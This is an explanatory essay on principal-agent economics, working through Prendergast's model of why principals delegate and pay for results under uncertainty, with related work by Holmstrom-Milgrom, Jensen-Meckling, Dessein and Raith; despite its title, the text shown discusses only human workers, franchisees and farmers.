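# Delegation judged by results under uncertainty: the economic theory and what it predicts about AI autonomy

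## The predicted trade-off between risk and incentives, and the data that did not fit it

Principal-agent theory studies how one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to do work when they want somewhat different things. Examples of principals and agents are shareholders and a chief executive, a landowner and a tenant farmer, and a restaurant chain and the person who runs one of its outlets. The principal has two broad options. Input monitoring means observing and rewarding what the agent does, such as how many hours they work, how much effort they make and whether they follow prescribed steps. Output-based pay ties the reward to a measure of the result, such as sales, profit or the size of a harvest. Firms often combine output-based pay with delegation, which means letting the agent choose what to do.

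Canice Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives an example of that combination. A firm runs large construction projects around the world and puts a manager in charge of each one. It knows from long experience how to do business in Canada, but it has little experience in Armenia, where the economy is unfamiliar. The manager in Canada earns a salary with a small bonus, while headquarters makes most of the decisions and mainly monitors his inputs. The manager in Armenia makes most of the decisions himself, and his pay depends on the project's profit. Prendergast does not name the firm or give figures, so the case is only an illustration.

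The puzzle is which manager bears the risk. The firm can measure a manager's performance more precisely in Canada, where profit is a fairly good guide to how well he worked. In Armenia, profit may swing for reasons that have nothing to do with him. The usual theory of incentive pay therefore predicts that the manager in Canada would get the profit-based contract and the manager in Armenia would get the salary.

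### The standard model

The theory's workhorse is a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987 and took further in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In its simplest form the agent chooses one thing, his effort e. The principal cannot see e and sees only measured output x:

x = e + ε

ε is noise, a random error in measured output that the agent cannot respond to. It has mean zero and variance σ². The agent's pay is W + βx, where W is a fixed sum and β is the piece rate, the share of each extra unit of measured output that goes to the agent. The piece rate is zero for an employee on a flat salary and one for a tenant who pays a fixed rent and keeps the whole crop.

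Effort costs the agent ce²/2, so c is the slope of his marginal cost: the higher it is, the faster each further unit of effort becomes burdensome. The agent also dislikes risk, to a degree r. With the particular utility function that Holmstrom and Milgrom use, an uncertain income is worth its average less r/2 times its variance. Since the variance of his pay is β²σ², the agent values the job at

W + βe − ce²/2 − (r/2)β²σ²

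He picks the effort that makes this as large as possible, which is e = β/c. The principal, who is indifferent to risk, knows that he will do so. The fixed sum W only divides the gains between the two of them, so the principal does best by maximising the total gain and then using W to claim a part of it. The total is expected output less the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

β/c − β²/(2c) − (r/2)β²σ²

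Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best piece rate:

β = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

In *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, a survey of contracts in retailing, Lafontaine and Slade (2013) follow the same steps with c set to 1. Prendergast uses the formula as his benchmark.

When r = c = 1, the best piece rate is 1 without noise, 0.5 at a noise variance of 1, and 0.2 at a variance of 4. At a rate of 1, the agent receives the full value of every extra unit he produces. A higher rate increases effort but also passes more of the noise into the agent's income, and because he is risk-averse, the firm must raise his average pay to compensate. More noise increases the compensation he needs but doesn't change how much effort a given rate produces. If the firm kept the rate at 0.5 after the variance rose to 4, the agent would produce 0.5 units on average and would need 0.5 units in compensation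 for risk, before any payment for his effort. At a rate of 0.2 he produces less, but the compensation for risk falls to 0.08. The model therefore predicts that output-based pay should be weaker where measured output is noisier, which economists call the risk-incentive trade-off.

The model assumes that pay is a straight-line function of output and that the agent chooses his effort only once. Both assumptions look artificial, but Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in their earlier paper that they offset each other. If the agent works continuously and can watch his results accumulate, the best contract still makes pay a straight-line function of the final total, and the agent works at a constant pace. They consider the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

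The trade-off also survives when the principal can observe inputs, provided the observation is imperfect. Lafontaine and Slade add a second signal, a direct but noisy reading of effort with an error variance of τ², and let the principal reward both. With c = 1 and unrelated errors, the best piece rate on output becomes

1/(1 + rσ² + σ²/τ²)

This still falls as output gets noisier. But it rises with τ², so the firm relies more on results where it has more trouble seeing what the agent does. The standard theory can thus accommodate the Armenian contract if headquarters cannot tell whether its manager in Armenia is working. Prendergast describes a different difficulty, in which headquarters might know exactly how the manager spends each day but not whether he is spending it well.

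### The evidence before 2002

Anyone who can measure both the risk in a setting and the strength of its incentives can test the prediction. Prendergast collected the studies that had tested it and classed each by whether it found a significant negative relation (as the theory predicts), a significant positive one, or neither, using the 5 percent level. The table gives his counts for the three groups on which he bases his case.

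| Group | Measure of risk | Measure of incentive | Negative | None | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives (11 studies) | Mostly the volatility of the firm's returns | Share of the firm that the executive holds | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers (3 studies) | Variance of profits, or variation in crop yields | Share of output that the farmer keeps | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising (5 studies) | Variation in sales, closures of outlets, forecast errors, or an index of uncertainty | Whether the firm contracts the selling out or keeps it in-house | 0 | 2 | 3 |

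A chief executive's nearest equivalent to a piece rate is his share of the firm. If he holds one percent of the stock, he gains one cent when the firm's value rises by a dollar. Some of the eleven studies covered only salary and bonus, which leaves out much of what ties an executive's wealth to results, but Prendergast found the rest no more conclusive. The count also depends on a few judgements. A study by Christopher Ittner and colleagues found a negative relation in a simple regression and none after a correction for reverse causation, and Prendergast entered it as "none". Had he used the simple regression, the count would have been four negative, four none and three positive.

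A count also gives strong and weak studies equal weight, and at least one strong study supports the theory. In *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1998) used a comprehensive sample of executives at large corporations. They found that pay responded about ten times as strongly to performance at the firms with the least volatile stock prices as at the firms with the most volatile. This held for both chief executives and other highly paid executives. They also argued that studies which ignore volatility underestimate how closely pay follows performance in general. The evidence on executives therefore seems "inconclusive", in Prendergast's word, rather than a refutation of the trade-off.

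The evidence on farming fits the theory less well. A sharecropper pays the landowner part of the harvest, so his piece rate is the fraction he keeps. In all three studies, that fraction was higher where returns were more variable, though three studies are a small sample.

A chain that wants to open an outlet can run it with a salaried manager or sell the right to run it to a franchisee, who uses the brand and pays a royalty. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, which amounts to a commission of at least 90 percent, while managers of company-owned stores typically receive no explicit incentives on sales or profit. The chain is therefore choosing between very strong and very weak output-based pay. The standard theory predicts that chains will franchise less in risky markets, but three of the five studies found that they franchise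 more. The other two, which found no significant relation, examined how manufacturers, of electronic components in one case, chose between their own sales staff and independent representatives.

Prendergast took this table from an earlier edition of Lafontaine and Slade's survey, and in their updated version they still call the pattern "unsupportive of the standard agency model". They acknowledge that the model concerns the risk borne by the person running the outlet, and that data on this risk hardly exist. Researchers have instead used stand-ins such as the variation in a whole sector's sales after removing the trend, or the fraction of the sector's outlets that closed. Causation may also run from incentives to sales variation, because a franchisee with strong incentives will react more to local conditions, which may make his sales vary more.

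Poor measurement probably does not explain the whole mismatch between the theory and the data. Prendergast allows that the measures of risk and pay may not reflect what workers face, though he thinks this is less of a problem for executives and franchisees, whose contracts researchers can see. Random error in a measure of risk usually pulls an estimated relation towards zero. It could account for the studies that found nothing, but it is a poor explanation for the six out of eight studies on farming and franchising that found a significant relation of the wrong sign. Publication bias may also have favoured the theory, since a journal is more likely to print a result that confirms a familiar prediction than one that finds nothing. Prendergast lists seven studies of other trades, including timber sales, natural gas contracts, sales forces and gold mining in California, and sees little systematic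 pattern in them. He adds a casual observation, for which he knew of no recent systematic study, that stock options are most common in high technology and large bonuses in finance, both of which are volatile industries.

Two other findings narrow down where the fault might lie. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, an earlier survey by Prendergast (1999), found considerable evidence that people respond to pay for performance, and much less that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. Incentives do work, then, and the trouble is elsewhere. The other finding concerns the cost of input monitoring. Prendergast lists eight studies that asked whether chains franchise more where outlets are hard to supervise, for instance because they are far from headquarters or have no sister outlets nearby, and all eight found that they do. Chains appear to weigh input monitoring against output-based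 pay, much as an economist would expect, but their behaviour departs from the formula on risk in particular.

### Two meanings of uncertainty

In these studies, "risk" covers two things. One is the noise of the standard model, such as a storm, a strike at a supplier or a mistake in the accounts. Noise changes the measured result, but the agent could not have responded to it by choosing differently. The other is uncertainty about the right action, which is greater when the principal sees a wider spread of possible payoffs from the available activities. Suppose the construction firm must either hire local crews or bring in its own. In Canada, headquarters knows roughly what each option will yield and loses little if it picks the worse one. In Armenia, one option may be worth far more than the other, and headquarters does not know which, but the manager on the spot may well know or be able to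 find out.

The standard model leaves out this second kind of uncertainty, because its agent decides only how hard to work, not what to work on. Prendergast remarks that agency theory typically equates uncertainty in the environment with measurement error. But while noise makes results a worse basis for pay, a principal who doesn't know the right action is less able to control the agent through instructions. Prendergast's explanation of the puzzle is that such principals delegate and then pay for results. He writes σ² for both kinds of uncertainty, which makes the difference easy to miss. In the benchmark formula, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the piece rate falls as it grows. In his own model, it is the variance of the payoffs to different activities, and a higher value favours output-based pay.

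A researcher who measures the volatility of a firm's returns, or of an outlet's sales, captures both kinds at once. *Uncertainty, Risk, and Incentives* (He, Li and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar distinction for executives, splitting the variance of a firm's output into passing shocks to cash flow, which it calls risk, and ignorance of how profitable the underlying project is, which it calls uncertainty. This second category differs slightly from Prendergast's, because here neither investors nor the manager knows the project's profitability, while in Prendergast's model the agent knows the payoffs and the principal does not. Under either definition, if the two components push pay in opposite directions, the sign of the overall relation depends on which is larger in a given sample, so one might expect a mix of positive, negative and null results. Prendergast accepts that putting risk on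 agents is a real drawback of strong incentives but argues that another influence can outweigh it, so he does not claim that riskier settings must always show stronger incentives.

In one of the farming studies, the economist C. H. Hanumantha Rao compared rice and tobacco farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Rice yields were much steadier, so the standard theory predicts that rice farmers would pay fixed rents and bear all the risk, since there was little of it, while tobacco farmers would share their crop with the landowner. Rao found that fixed rents were more common for tobacco. As Prendergast recounts it, Rao's explanation was that tobacco farmers had more to decide. Land that suits rice seldom suits anything else, and when the relative price of rice rose by 10 percent, farmers increased the area under rice by less than 1 percent. Tobacco farmers had more ways to respond to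 price changes, and under a fixed rent they kept the whole gain from responding well.

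## Why uncertainty leads a principal to delegate and pay for results

Rao traced the difference between tobacco and rice to how much the farmer had to decide. Prendergast modeled the same idea without risk aversion. His principal and agent both care only about average payoffs, so the agent needs no extra pay for bearing risk. In the standard formula, risk aversion r is then zero and the best piece rate is one, however noisy the output. Any link between uncertainty and pay in his model must therefore come from the principal not knowing the right action.

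### What the agent knows and what the principal can see

The agent works on one of n activities. For a sales representative these might be n possible customers. Activity i has a payoff p_i, and the output from working on it is

y_i = p_i + e_i

where e_i is the effort he puts in. He can work on only one activity, because the fixed cost of starting a second is too high. The payoffs vary around their means with standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty about the right action. The agent knows every p_i by the time he chooses, while the principal knows only how the payoffs are distributed. Prendergast's examples of such knowledge include which customers to pursue and which subordinate to let go.

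Effort costs the agent C(e), and each further unit costs more than the one before. Since an extra unit of effort adds one unit of output on any activity, the right amount of effort, e*, is where the marginal cost equals one. The principal can observe effort and the choice of activity at a cost of m_e, or measure and reward output at a cost of m_y. Prendergast assumes that m_y exceeds m_e.

The agent also gets a private benefit B from one activity, his favourite, and none from the others. The principal thinks each activity is equally likely to be the favourite. B is too small to justify choosing the favourite over a clearly better activity. At first Prendergast also assumes that the agent's tastes are unrelated to the payoffs.

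This principal can check whether the agent is working and how hard, unlike the principal in the standard model. The only thing she doesn't know is what he should work on.

### Why paying for effort does not produce the right choice

Suppose B is zero. The principal observes effort and pays the agent just enough to compensate him for it, up to e*. The agent earns the same on every activity, so he has no reason to avoid the best one, and Prendergast assumes that he picks it. The principal gets the right effort on the right activity at the lower monitoring cost, so output-based pay would waste money.

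Even a very small B undoes this arrangement. The agent's pay still covers his effort on any activity, but his favourite now gives him something extra, so he picks it regardless of its value to the principal. He still works as hard as she wants, and she can verify that he does. But because his tastes are unrelated to the payoffs, the activity he picks is on average no better than one drawn at random.

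The principal can forbid some activities and penalise the agent for working on them. If one activity looks best beforehand, she does better to assign it and pay the agent for effort on it. If they all look equally good, a restriction gains her nothing and may stop the agent from doing what he enjoys. She might as well let him choose, since he will accept a slightly lower salary for a job he expects to enjoy.

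The principal might also try to draw out the agent's knowledge with prices, for example by charging him a fee of B to switch from the assigned activity to another. Prendergast finds that this does no better than a plain assignment. An agent whose pay depends on effort doesn't care about the payoffs, so what he will pay to switch depends only on what he enjoys.

Paying for output makes the agent care which activity he chooses. At a piece rate of one, he keeps everything he produces and pays the principal a fixed sum for the job. *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk* (Autor, 2003), a lecture note on the standard model, describes this contract as renting the job to the worker. The agent now wants the activity with the highest payoff, except when the payoffs are close enough for B to change his choice, and he chooses effort e* without anyone watching him. In the standard model, the piece rate motivates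 him to work. Here, the principal could get the same effort more cheaply by observing it, and she pays for output because she wants a better choice of activity.

The agent signs the contract before he learns the payoffs, so he cannot use that knowledge to bargain for better terms. The principal can set the fixed sum to take the whole expected gain, including the agent's expected private benefit, so she picks whichever arrangement produces the larger total. This works only if the agent can pay for the job up front or bear a loss if every payoff turns out badly. In *Delegation and incentives*, Bester and Krähmer (2008) study an agent who chooses his effort after he or the principal has selected a project. They find that the need to motivate effort makes the principal less likely to let the agent select the project, and that she should never let him select it if limited liability protects him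 from losses. Their model also differs from Prendergast's in other ways, but the contrast suggests that his result fits a franchisee with capital better than an employee with no savings.

### The threshold for two activities

In Prendergast's simplest case, two activities look identical to the principal, and each payoff is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The value of the agent's choice is the expected value of the larger payoff. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Here the average is zero in expectation. The gap is normally distributed with variance 2σ², so its expected absolute value is 2σ/√π. Half of this is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

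If the principal pays for effort and lets the agent choose, the expected total gain is

e* − C(e*) + B − m_e

The agent always gets his private benefit, and the payoff averages zero. If she pays for output, the expected total gain is

σ/√π + e* − C(e*) + B/2 − m_y

The agent now picks the better activity, which is his favourite half the time. Effort is the same under both contracts and drops out of the comparison, so the principal should delegate and pay for output when

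σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

The left side is the value of a better choice. The right side is the extra cost of measuring output plus the enjoyment the agent gives up. Only the left side depends on σ, so there is a single threshold. The principal monitors inputs when σ is below it and pays for output when σ is above it.

Suppose that m_e = 1, m_y = 3 and B = 0.2. The right side is then 2.1, and the threshold for σ is 2.1 × √π, or about 3.72. If effort costs e²/8, the best effort is 4, which adds 2 units net of its cost. These values give the following totals.

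| σ | Total gain, paying for effort | Total gain, paying for output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| 3.72 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.49 |

Under input monitoring, a wider spread of payoffs doesn't change the principal's average payoff, because good and bad surprises cancel out. An agent who can see the payoffs can choose the options that are better than expected and avoid those that are worse, so he can do better when the spread is wider. The construction firm would lose much of that benefit if it told its manager in Armenia what to do.

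In the model, both managers work at e*, the one in Canada because headquarters watches him and the other because he keeps the profit. Prendergast points out that researchers usually see only the rewards for output, so a worker whose inputs are closely monitored looks to them like a worker with weak incentives.

The threshold depends heavily on the two monitoring costs. If observing effort cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 3.72 to about 1.95. This fits the finding that chains franchise more of the outlets that are hard to supervise. The assumption that output costs more to monitor than effort is less secure. Autor asks why this should be true and suggests that the answer will vary with the context. If monitoring output cost less than monitoring effort by more than B/2, the principal would pay for output at every level of σ.

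Prendergast treats m_y as a stand-in for everything that makes output-based pay costly, including the risk it puts on workers and the distortions it causes in their behaviour. He does not mean it literally as the cost of collecting figures, because a firm with agents who are indifferent to risk could cut that cost by checking output only occasionally and raising the reward to match.

### When one activity looks better beforehand

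A principal usually has some idea of which activities tend to work, so knowing nothing about their relative merits is an extreme case. Prendergast models this partial knowledge with two activities. Each activity's payoff is uniformly distributed within x of its mean, and the second activity's mean is higher by Δ. The standard deviation of each payoff is x/√3, so a larger x means more uncertainty.

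Under input monitoring, the principal now assigns the second activity and pays for effort on it. The agent's knowledge is valuable only when the first activity turns out to be better after all. If Δ is at least 2x, the two ranges do not overlap, so this never happens and the agent's choice adds nothing. Otherwise the expected gain from letting him choose is

(2x − Δ)³/(24x²)

The value the agent's choice adds is the chance that the assigned activity is the wrong one, (2x − Δ)²/(8x²), multiplied by the average loss when it is, (2x − Δ)/3. Both rise with uncertainty, x. With Δ = 1 and x = 1, the principal is wrong one time in eight and loses a third of a unit on average when she is, so the agent's choice adds only 0.04. At x = 3, she is wrong about 35 percent of the time and loses 1.67 units on average when she is, so his choice adds 0.58.

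The private benefit doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent has an even chance of getting his favourite activity under either contract. Delegation with output-based pay is therefore better when the gain exceeds m_y − m_e. With the monitoring costs used above, x has to exceed about 7.4, a standard deviation of 4.3. If the two activities had looked identical, 3.6 would have been enough. The more the principal knows in advance, the more uncertainty is needed to make delegation the better choice.

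For activities with the same mean, Prendergast's result extends beyond particular distributions. If σ stretches the distribution of payoffs without changing its shape, the expected value of the best of n payoffs is the mean plus a constant times σ, so there is always a single threshold. For activities with different means, he proves no general result and relies on the uniform distribution, for which the gain never falls as x rises.

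### Complex jobs

Prendergast measures a job's complexity by n, the number of activities the agent might work on. With three identical normal payoffs, the best is worth 3σ/(2√π) on average, or about 0.85σ. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum of Three Independent Normals*, a note on Purdue University's statistics site, derives this formula as a special case. The agent gives up slightly more enjoyment, 2B/3 instead of B/2, because the best activity is less likely to be his favourite. With the same costs as before, the threshold for σ falls from about 3.72 with two activities to 2.52 with three, 1.86 with five and 1.42 with ten.

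In this model, output-based pay suits complex jobs because a longer list of possible tasks makes it harder for the principal to specify the best one. If everyone knows which tasks a worker should do, the firm can pay him for doing them.

This runs against a well-known argument by Holmstrom and Milgrom that, in complex jobs, rewarding the parts that can be measured draws effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. Prendergast accepts that output-based pay has greater drawbacks in such jobs but argues that it also has greater benefits there. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the firm has a good overall measure of performance. A restaurant's profit reflects most of what its manager does, while students' test scores leave out much of what a teacher does. The model also assumes that the agent knows every payoff without having to investigate, however long the list. If he had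 to investigate each activity himself, the threshold might fall more slowly.

### Discretion within limits

When there are more than two possible activities, the principal can also rule out the least promising ones and let the agent choose among the rest, while still paying him for effort. Prendergast shows that this can be the best arrangement when uncertainty is moderate.

Suppose that three activities have average payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, and that each payoff lies within x of its average. With m_e, m_y and B as before, his formulas imply that the principal assigns the third activity when x is below about 3.7. When x is between about 3.7 and 6.3, she excludes the first activity and lets the agent choose between the other two, but still pays for effort. When x is above about 6.3, she lets the agent choose among all three and pays for output.

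The middle arrangement works because it sometimes excludes the agent's favourite activity, even though an agent whose pay depends on effort has no reason to care about payoffs. In two cases out of three, his favourite is one of the two permitted activities, and he takes it. The principal then does worse than with the third activity alone, because the permitted activities average 0.5 and the third averages 1. In the remaining case, his favourite is excluded. He then has nothing to gain from either permitted activity, so he is willing to pick the better one for the principal. The value of that choice grows with x, until it outweighs the loss in the other two cases.

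Delegation therefore does not always come with output-based pay. If output were impossible to measure, a principal facing enough uncertainty would still stop assigning the third activity and let the agent choose between two. An employer who pays a professional a fixed salary and allows some discretion may be doing much the same.

### Letting the agent report what he knows

The principal could also ask the agent which activities are worth pursuing. The agent has no reason to answer honestly if his answer could stop him from pursuing his favourite, but Prendergast finds one kind of report that helps both sides. With three activities, the agent proposes two, his favourite and the one with the best payoff, and the principal picks one of them at random. If his favourite also has the best payoff, the agent adds another activity. His favourite has an even chance of being picked whatever else he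 proposes, so he loses nothing by naming the best activity. The principal benefits because the best activity is always one of the two.

Reporting makes input monitoring more attractive and so raises the threshold for output-based pay. With the numbers used here, Prendergast's formula raises the threshold from 2.52 when the agent cannot report to about 4.81 when it can. This seems too high, because the formula treats the second proposal as if it had an average payoff. The second proposal is never the best of the three, so its expected payoff is below average. Correcting for this, and assuming that the agent picks any filler proposal at random, gives a threshold of about 3.2. Reporting therefore narrows the range in which output-based pay is better by less than the published formula suggests, and the principal still switches to output-based pay when uncertainty is high enough.

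The scheme is also fragile because it relies on the agent being completely indifferent among the activities other than his favourite. If he had even a slight preference for one of them, he would propose it instead of the best one, and the principal would learn only about his tastes from his report. Prendergast acknowledges this and says he assumes honest reports to give communication its best chance.

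### Instructions that go out of date

Uncertainty may favor output-based pay even when the agent knows no more than the principal. Prendergast describes a new firm in which nobody knows what an employee should be doing a few months from now. If the firm wrote instructions today, it would have to revise them each time circumstances changed, and every revision takes time and negotiation. A contract that rewards profit can stay the same while the employee changes what he does. The firm then pays for output to avoid rewriting instructions, and this benefit grows with uncertainty, just as the value of the agent's private knowledge does.

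Prendergast extends the idea to uncertainty about the agent himself. Many employers set a task and a deadline and let the worker decide when to do it. The worker knows when he is alert enough for difficult work and when he is fit only for routine. An employer who also knew this hour by hour could set his schedule. Because she doesn't, she lets him arrange his own day and checks that he finishes the task. Prendergast describes this case without a formula.

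### When the agent wants what the principal wants

So far the agent's tastes have been unrelated to the payoffs, but in practice the two often align, as when an engineer enjoys the projects most likely to succeed. Suppose that with probability ρ the agent's favourite activity is also the best one, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. With two normal payoffs, as before, an agent who is paid for effort and free to choose now yields an average payoff of ρσ/√π instead of zero. Output-based pay can improve the choice only when the two are unrelated, which divides the threshold for σ in Prendergast's formula by 1 − ρ.

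With ρ = 0.5, the agent's favourite is the best activity three times out of four, and the threshold doubles from 3.72 to 7.44. With ρ = 0.9, it is about 37. A principal who can find agents with the right tastes can therefore leave them free to choose, even in very uncertain settings, without paying them for results. The threshold disappears only if ρ = 1, because any remaining disagreement hurts the principal badly once the stakes are large enough.

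### When the principal knows more than the agent

Most of these variations still assume that the agent knows more than the principal. In *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases*, Prendergast (2012) wrote that workers knowing more than their bosses "seems far from ubiquitous", and he modelled the opposite case. In his model, the boss knows which task is most productive and assigns the worker to it, but the firm can measure output on only some tasks.

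The simplest version has one task whose output is measured and one whose output is not. If the worker has made an effort, each task is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, which only the boss can see. The boss pays the worker a share β of any measured output. Because the boss keeps only 1 − β of what the measured task produces but all of what the other produces, he is tempted to assign the worker to the unmeasured task even when it is worth less. The worker expects this when he decides whether to make the effort, and his expected reward for it is β(1 − β)/3. A higher share pays him more when he gets the measured task but makes that assignment less likely. His expected reward is highest at a share of one half, where it is 1/12. Yet his effort is worth 2/3 on average if the boss assigns him to the more valuable task. If the effort costs him 0.1, it is worth making, but he won't make it whatever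 share he is offered.

More options make this problem worse. With two tasks of each kind, the value of effort rises to 0.8, but the largest reward the firm can credibly offer falls to about 0.06. A longer list of activities strengthens the case for output-based pay when the agent chooses from it, as in the 2002 model, but weakens the case when the boss chooses. The effect of complexity therefore depends on which side has better information, and a study that measured only the number of tasks in a job could find either result.

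### The cost of risk

Prendergast left risk costs out of the 2002 model to isolate the effect of uncertainty on delegation, not because he thought them unimportant. Autor notes that, in this model, output-based pay shifts risk to agents precisely when risk is high.

In the example with two normal payoffs, an agent with a piece rate of one receives the larger payoff, whose variance is about 0.68σ². Under the standard model's rule, he needs r/2 times that variance as compensation for the risk. The rule is only approximate here because the larger of two normal payoffs is not itself normally distributed, which is why Prendergast offers no exact formula. The value of the agent's choice grows in proportion to σ, while the compensation he needs grows in proportion to σ².

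With r = 0.1 and the monitoring costs used above, output-based pay at σ = 4 is better by 0.16 before the cost of risk, which is about 0.55, so the principal should go back to paying for effort. At a piece rate of one, output-based pay is now better only when σ is between roughly 5.6 and 10.9. With r = 0.15, it is never better. Noise in measured output would narrow the range further, because it adds to the variance of the agent's pay without adding to the value of his choice.

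The principal can respond by lowering the piece rate. The agent needs only enough of a stake to prefer the best activity to his favourite, and at a piece rate of one half he does so whenever the gap between the payoffs exceeds 0.4. Cutting the rate from one to one half reduces his effort, which costs half a unit in this example, but it also reduces the cost of risk by three quarters. At σ = 12 and r = 0.1, a piece rate of one half is comfortably better than input monitoring, which is in turn better than a piece rate of one.

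When agents dislike risk, uncertainty can therefore affect pay in two ways. It makes a principal more likely to delegate and pay for output, and it lowers the piece rate she offers the agents she pays that way. Applying this to franchising, Prendergast expects chains to franchise more in uncertain markets. Among franchisees, he expects the strength of incentives to be unrelated to uncertainty or, if the franchisees are risk-averse, to be lower where uncertainty is greater, as in the standard theory.

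## What the agent knows, and when to reward both inputs and results

Prendergast's argument depends on the agent knowing something that the principal cannot easily learn from him. If the manager in Armenia could put everything he knew into a report, headquarters could read it, choose the best activity itself and pay him for carrying it out. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) explains why such a report is often impractical. It calls knowledge specific when it is hard to transfer from one person to another and general when it is easy, and treats the two as ends of a scale.

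### Moving the decision to the knowledge

Prices and quantities are general knowledge, because a store can send its sales total to headquarters in a single line. Specific knowledge includes the quirks of a machine, the skills of a particular worker, or the half-empty freighter about to leave port. The freighter example comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners could not make use of such knowledge. A planner could add up the empty cargo space on every ship, but a merchant with goods to move needs to know which ship has room, where it is and when it sails.

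Jensen and Meckling consider knowledge transferred only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics textbook does not transfer physics to the buyer, so they count scientific knowledge as specific even though it applies everywhere. Learning also takes time, and an opportunity may disappear before headquarters understands the facts.

Transferring knowledge also costs more when nobody knows in advance which fact will matter. After a project has failed, it may be obvious that a single local custom caused the trouble and that the manager could have described it in one sentence. But to be sure of passing it on beforehand, he would have had to report everything of the kind that he knew, most of which headquarters would never have used. The relevant cost is that of transferring all this material, which is probably lower in Canada, where headquarters has learned which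 questions to ask.

A firm makes better decisions when the person who decides also has the relevant knowledge. To bring this about, it can move either the knowledge or the decision. Specific knowledge is costly to transfer, so moving the decision is cheaper, but the person who receives the decision has his own aims. Jensen and Meckling consider a decision moving down the hierarchy from the chief executive towards the person who knows most. The cost of mistakes due to poor information falls along the way, while the cost of conflicting aims rises at an increasing rate. The firm should stop where another step down would add as much to the cost of conflicting aims as it saves on mistakes due to poor information. In their diagram, this point comes before the decision reaches the best-informed person, so even a well-run firm makes some mistakes because of poor information and some because of conflicting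 aims.

People at the top of a firm can have specific knowledge, just as those at the bottom do. A machine operator knows his machine, and the chief financial officer probably knows best how much the firm should borrow. Better communication can therefore move decisions up or down the firm. At Mrs. Fields' Cookies, a chain of shops, new technology gave headquarters detailed and timely information about each store, and headquarters began sending stores daily and even hourly instructions. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, used satellite television to show its buyers' goods to store managers, who then chose stock to suit local tastes.

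Once the firm delegates a decision, it must give the agent a reason to decide well. An owner already has one, because a bad decision lowers the price he could get for his business. An employee cannot sell his position, so his employer has to measure and reward his performance instead. A franchisee is in between, because he can sell the outlet, but often only to a buyer the chain approves. The resale price gives him a stake in profits earned after he leaves, which an annual bonus would not do.

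### Authority and advice

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the right to make a decision from actual control over it. A boss may have the right to reject any proposal, but if she knows too little to judge them, she will usually approve what her subordinate suggests, because their interests overlap enough to make his choice better for her than a blind one. In their model, both can make an effort to learn about the possible projects. The more the boss learns, the more often she overrules her subordinate, and the less reason he has to investigate. Giving him the formal right to decide encourages him to learn more, but he may then choose projects that she would have rejected. Prendergast's model leaves out this benefit of delegation because its agent knows every payoff from the start.

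A principal who wants to keep the decision can ask the agent for advice, but an agent with different aims will slant it. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that the principal often does better by letting the agent decide. Suppose that headquarters must choose the size of a plant on a scale from 0 to 1, that every best size is equally likely, and that the loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error. The manager knows the best size but always wants a plant 0.1 larger. If headquarters believed whatever figure he gave, he would exaggerate it. The most informative report that he has no reason to falsify is whether the best size is above or below 0.3. The average loss is about 0.031 if headquarters acts on that report, 0.010 if it lets the manager build the plant he wants, and 0.083 if it chooses without his advice.

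In this example, delegation is best as long as the manager's bias is less than about 0.29 of the range of possible sizes. Above that, headquarters should ignore him and decide alone. Because the limit is a fraction of the range, headquarters can tolerate a larger bias when it is more uncertain about the right size. This is another case in which uncertainty favours delegation without output-based pay.

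### Paying for effort and results together

Prendergast's principal monitors either inputs or output, and switches to output when uncertainty passes a threshold. In *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, Raith (2008) studied a principal who can use both at once. He found that pay based on inputs exposes the agent to the least income risk, but only pay based on output encourages the agent to use his knowledge efficiently. In general, the best contract uses both.

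Rewarding both inputs and results can be best even when nobody minds income risk, as an example with one task shows. The agent chooses how much effort to make, at a cost to him of half its square. The project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the principal, or fails. The chance of success is his effort multiplied by his productivity, which is equally likely to be 1 + u or 1 − u, so u is the spread of productivity. Before choosing his effort, the agent receives a hint about which value his productivity has. The hint is right with probability (1 + q)/2, so q measures the quality of his knowledge, from a guess at q = 0 to certainty at q = 1.

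The principal observes effort perfectly and at no cost, but she never sees the hint. She also has a measure of output that is accurate with probability 1 − z and is otherwise a coin toss, so z is the noise in the measure. Both parties care only about averages, and the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. The principal offers one rate for each unit of effort and another for a measured success. The best rates are:

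effort rate = z/(4(1 − z)q²u²)

output rate = 1/(2(1 − z)) − z/(4(1 − z)²q²u²)

The agent's effort equals the effort rate plus the product of (1 − z), the output rate and the productivity he expects after the hint. His productivity averages 1, and substituting the two formulas gives an average effort of one half for any z, q and u. The mix of rates therefore affects when he works hard but not his average effort. The table shows this for z = 0.2 and u = 0.6.

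| Quality of knowledge, q | Effort rate | Output rate | Effort after a good hint | Effort after a bad hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

If the principal paid only for effort, the agent would supply an effort of one half whichever hint he received. She would get the amount of work she paid for, but he would not work harder when effort was worth most. An agent who knows more can time his effort better, so the principal moves part of his reward from effort to output.

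Here the principal rewards output even though she observes the agent's effort perfectly, because she wants him to act on a hint that she cannot see. In the standard model, she would then put no weight on output, because output is useful only as evidence of effort. Once she knows his effort, rewarding output would only add risk.

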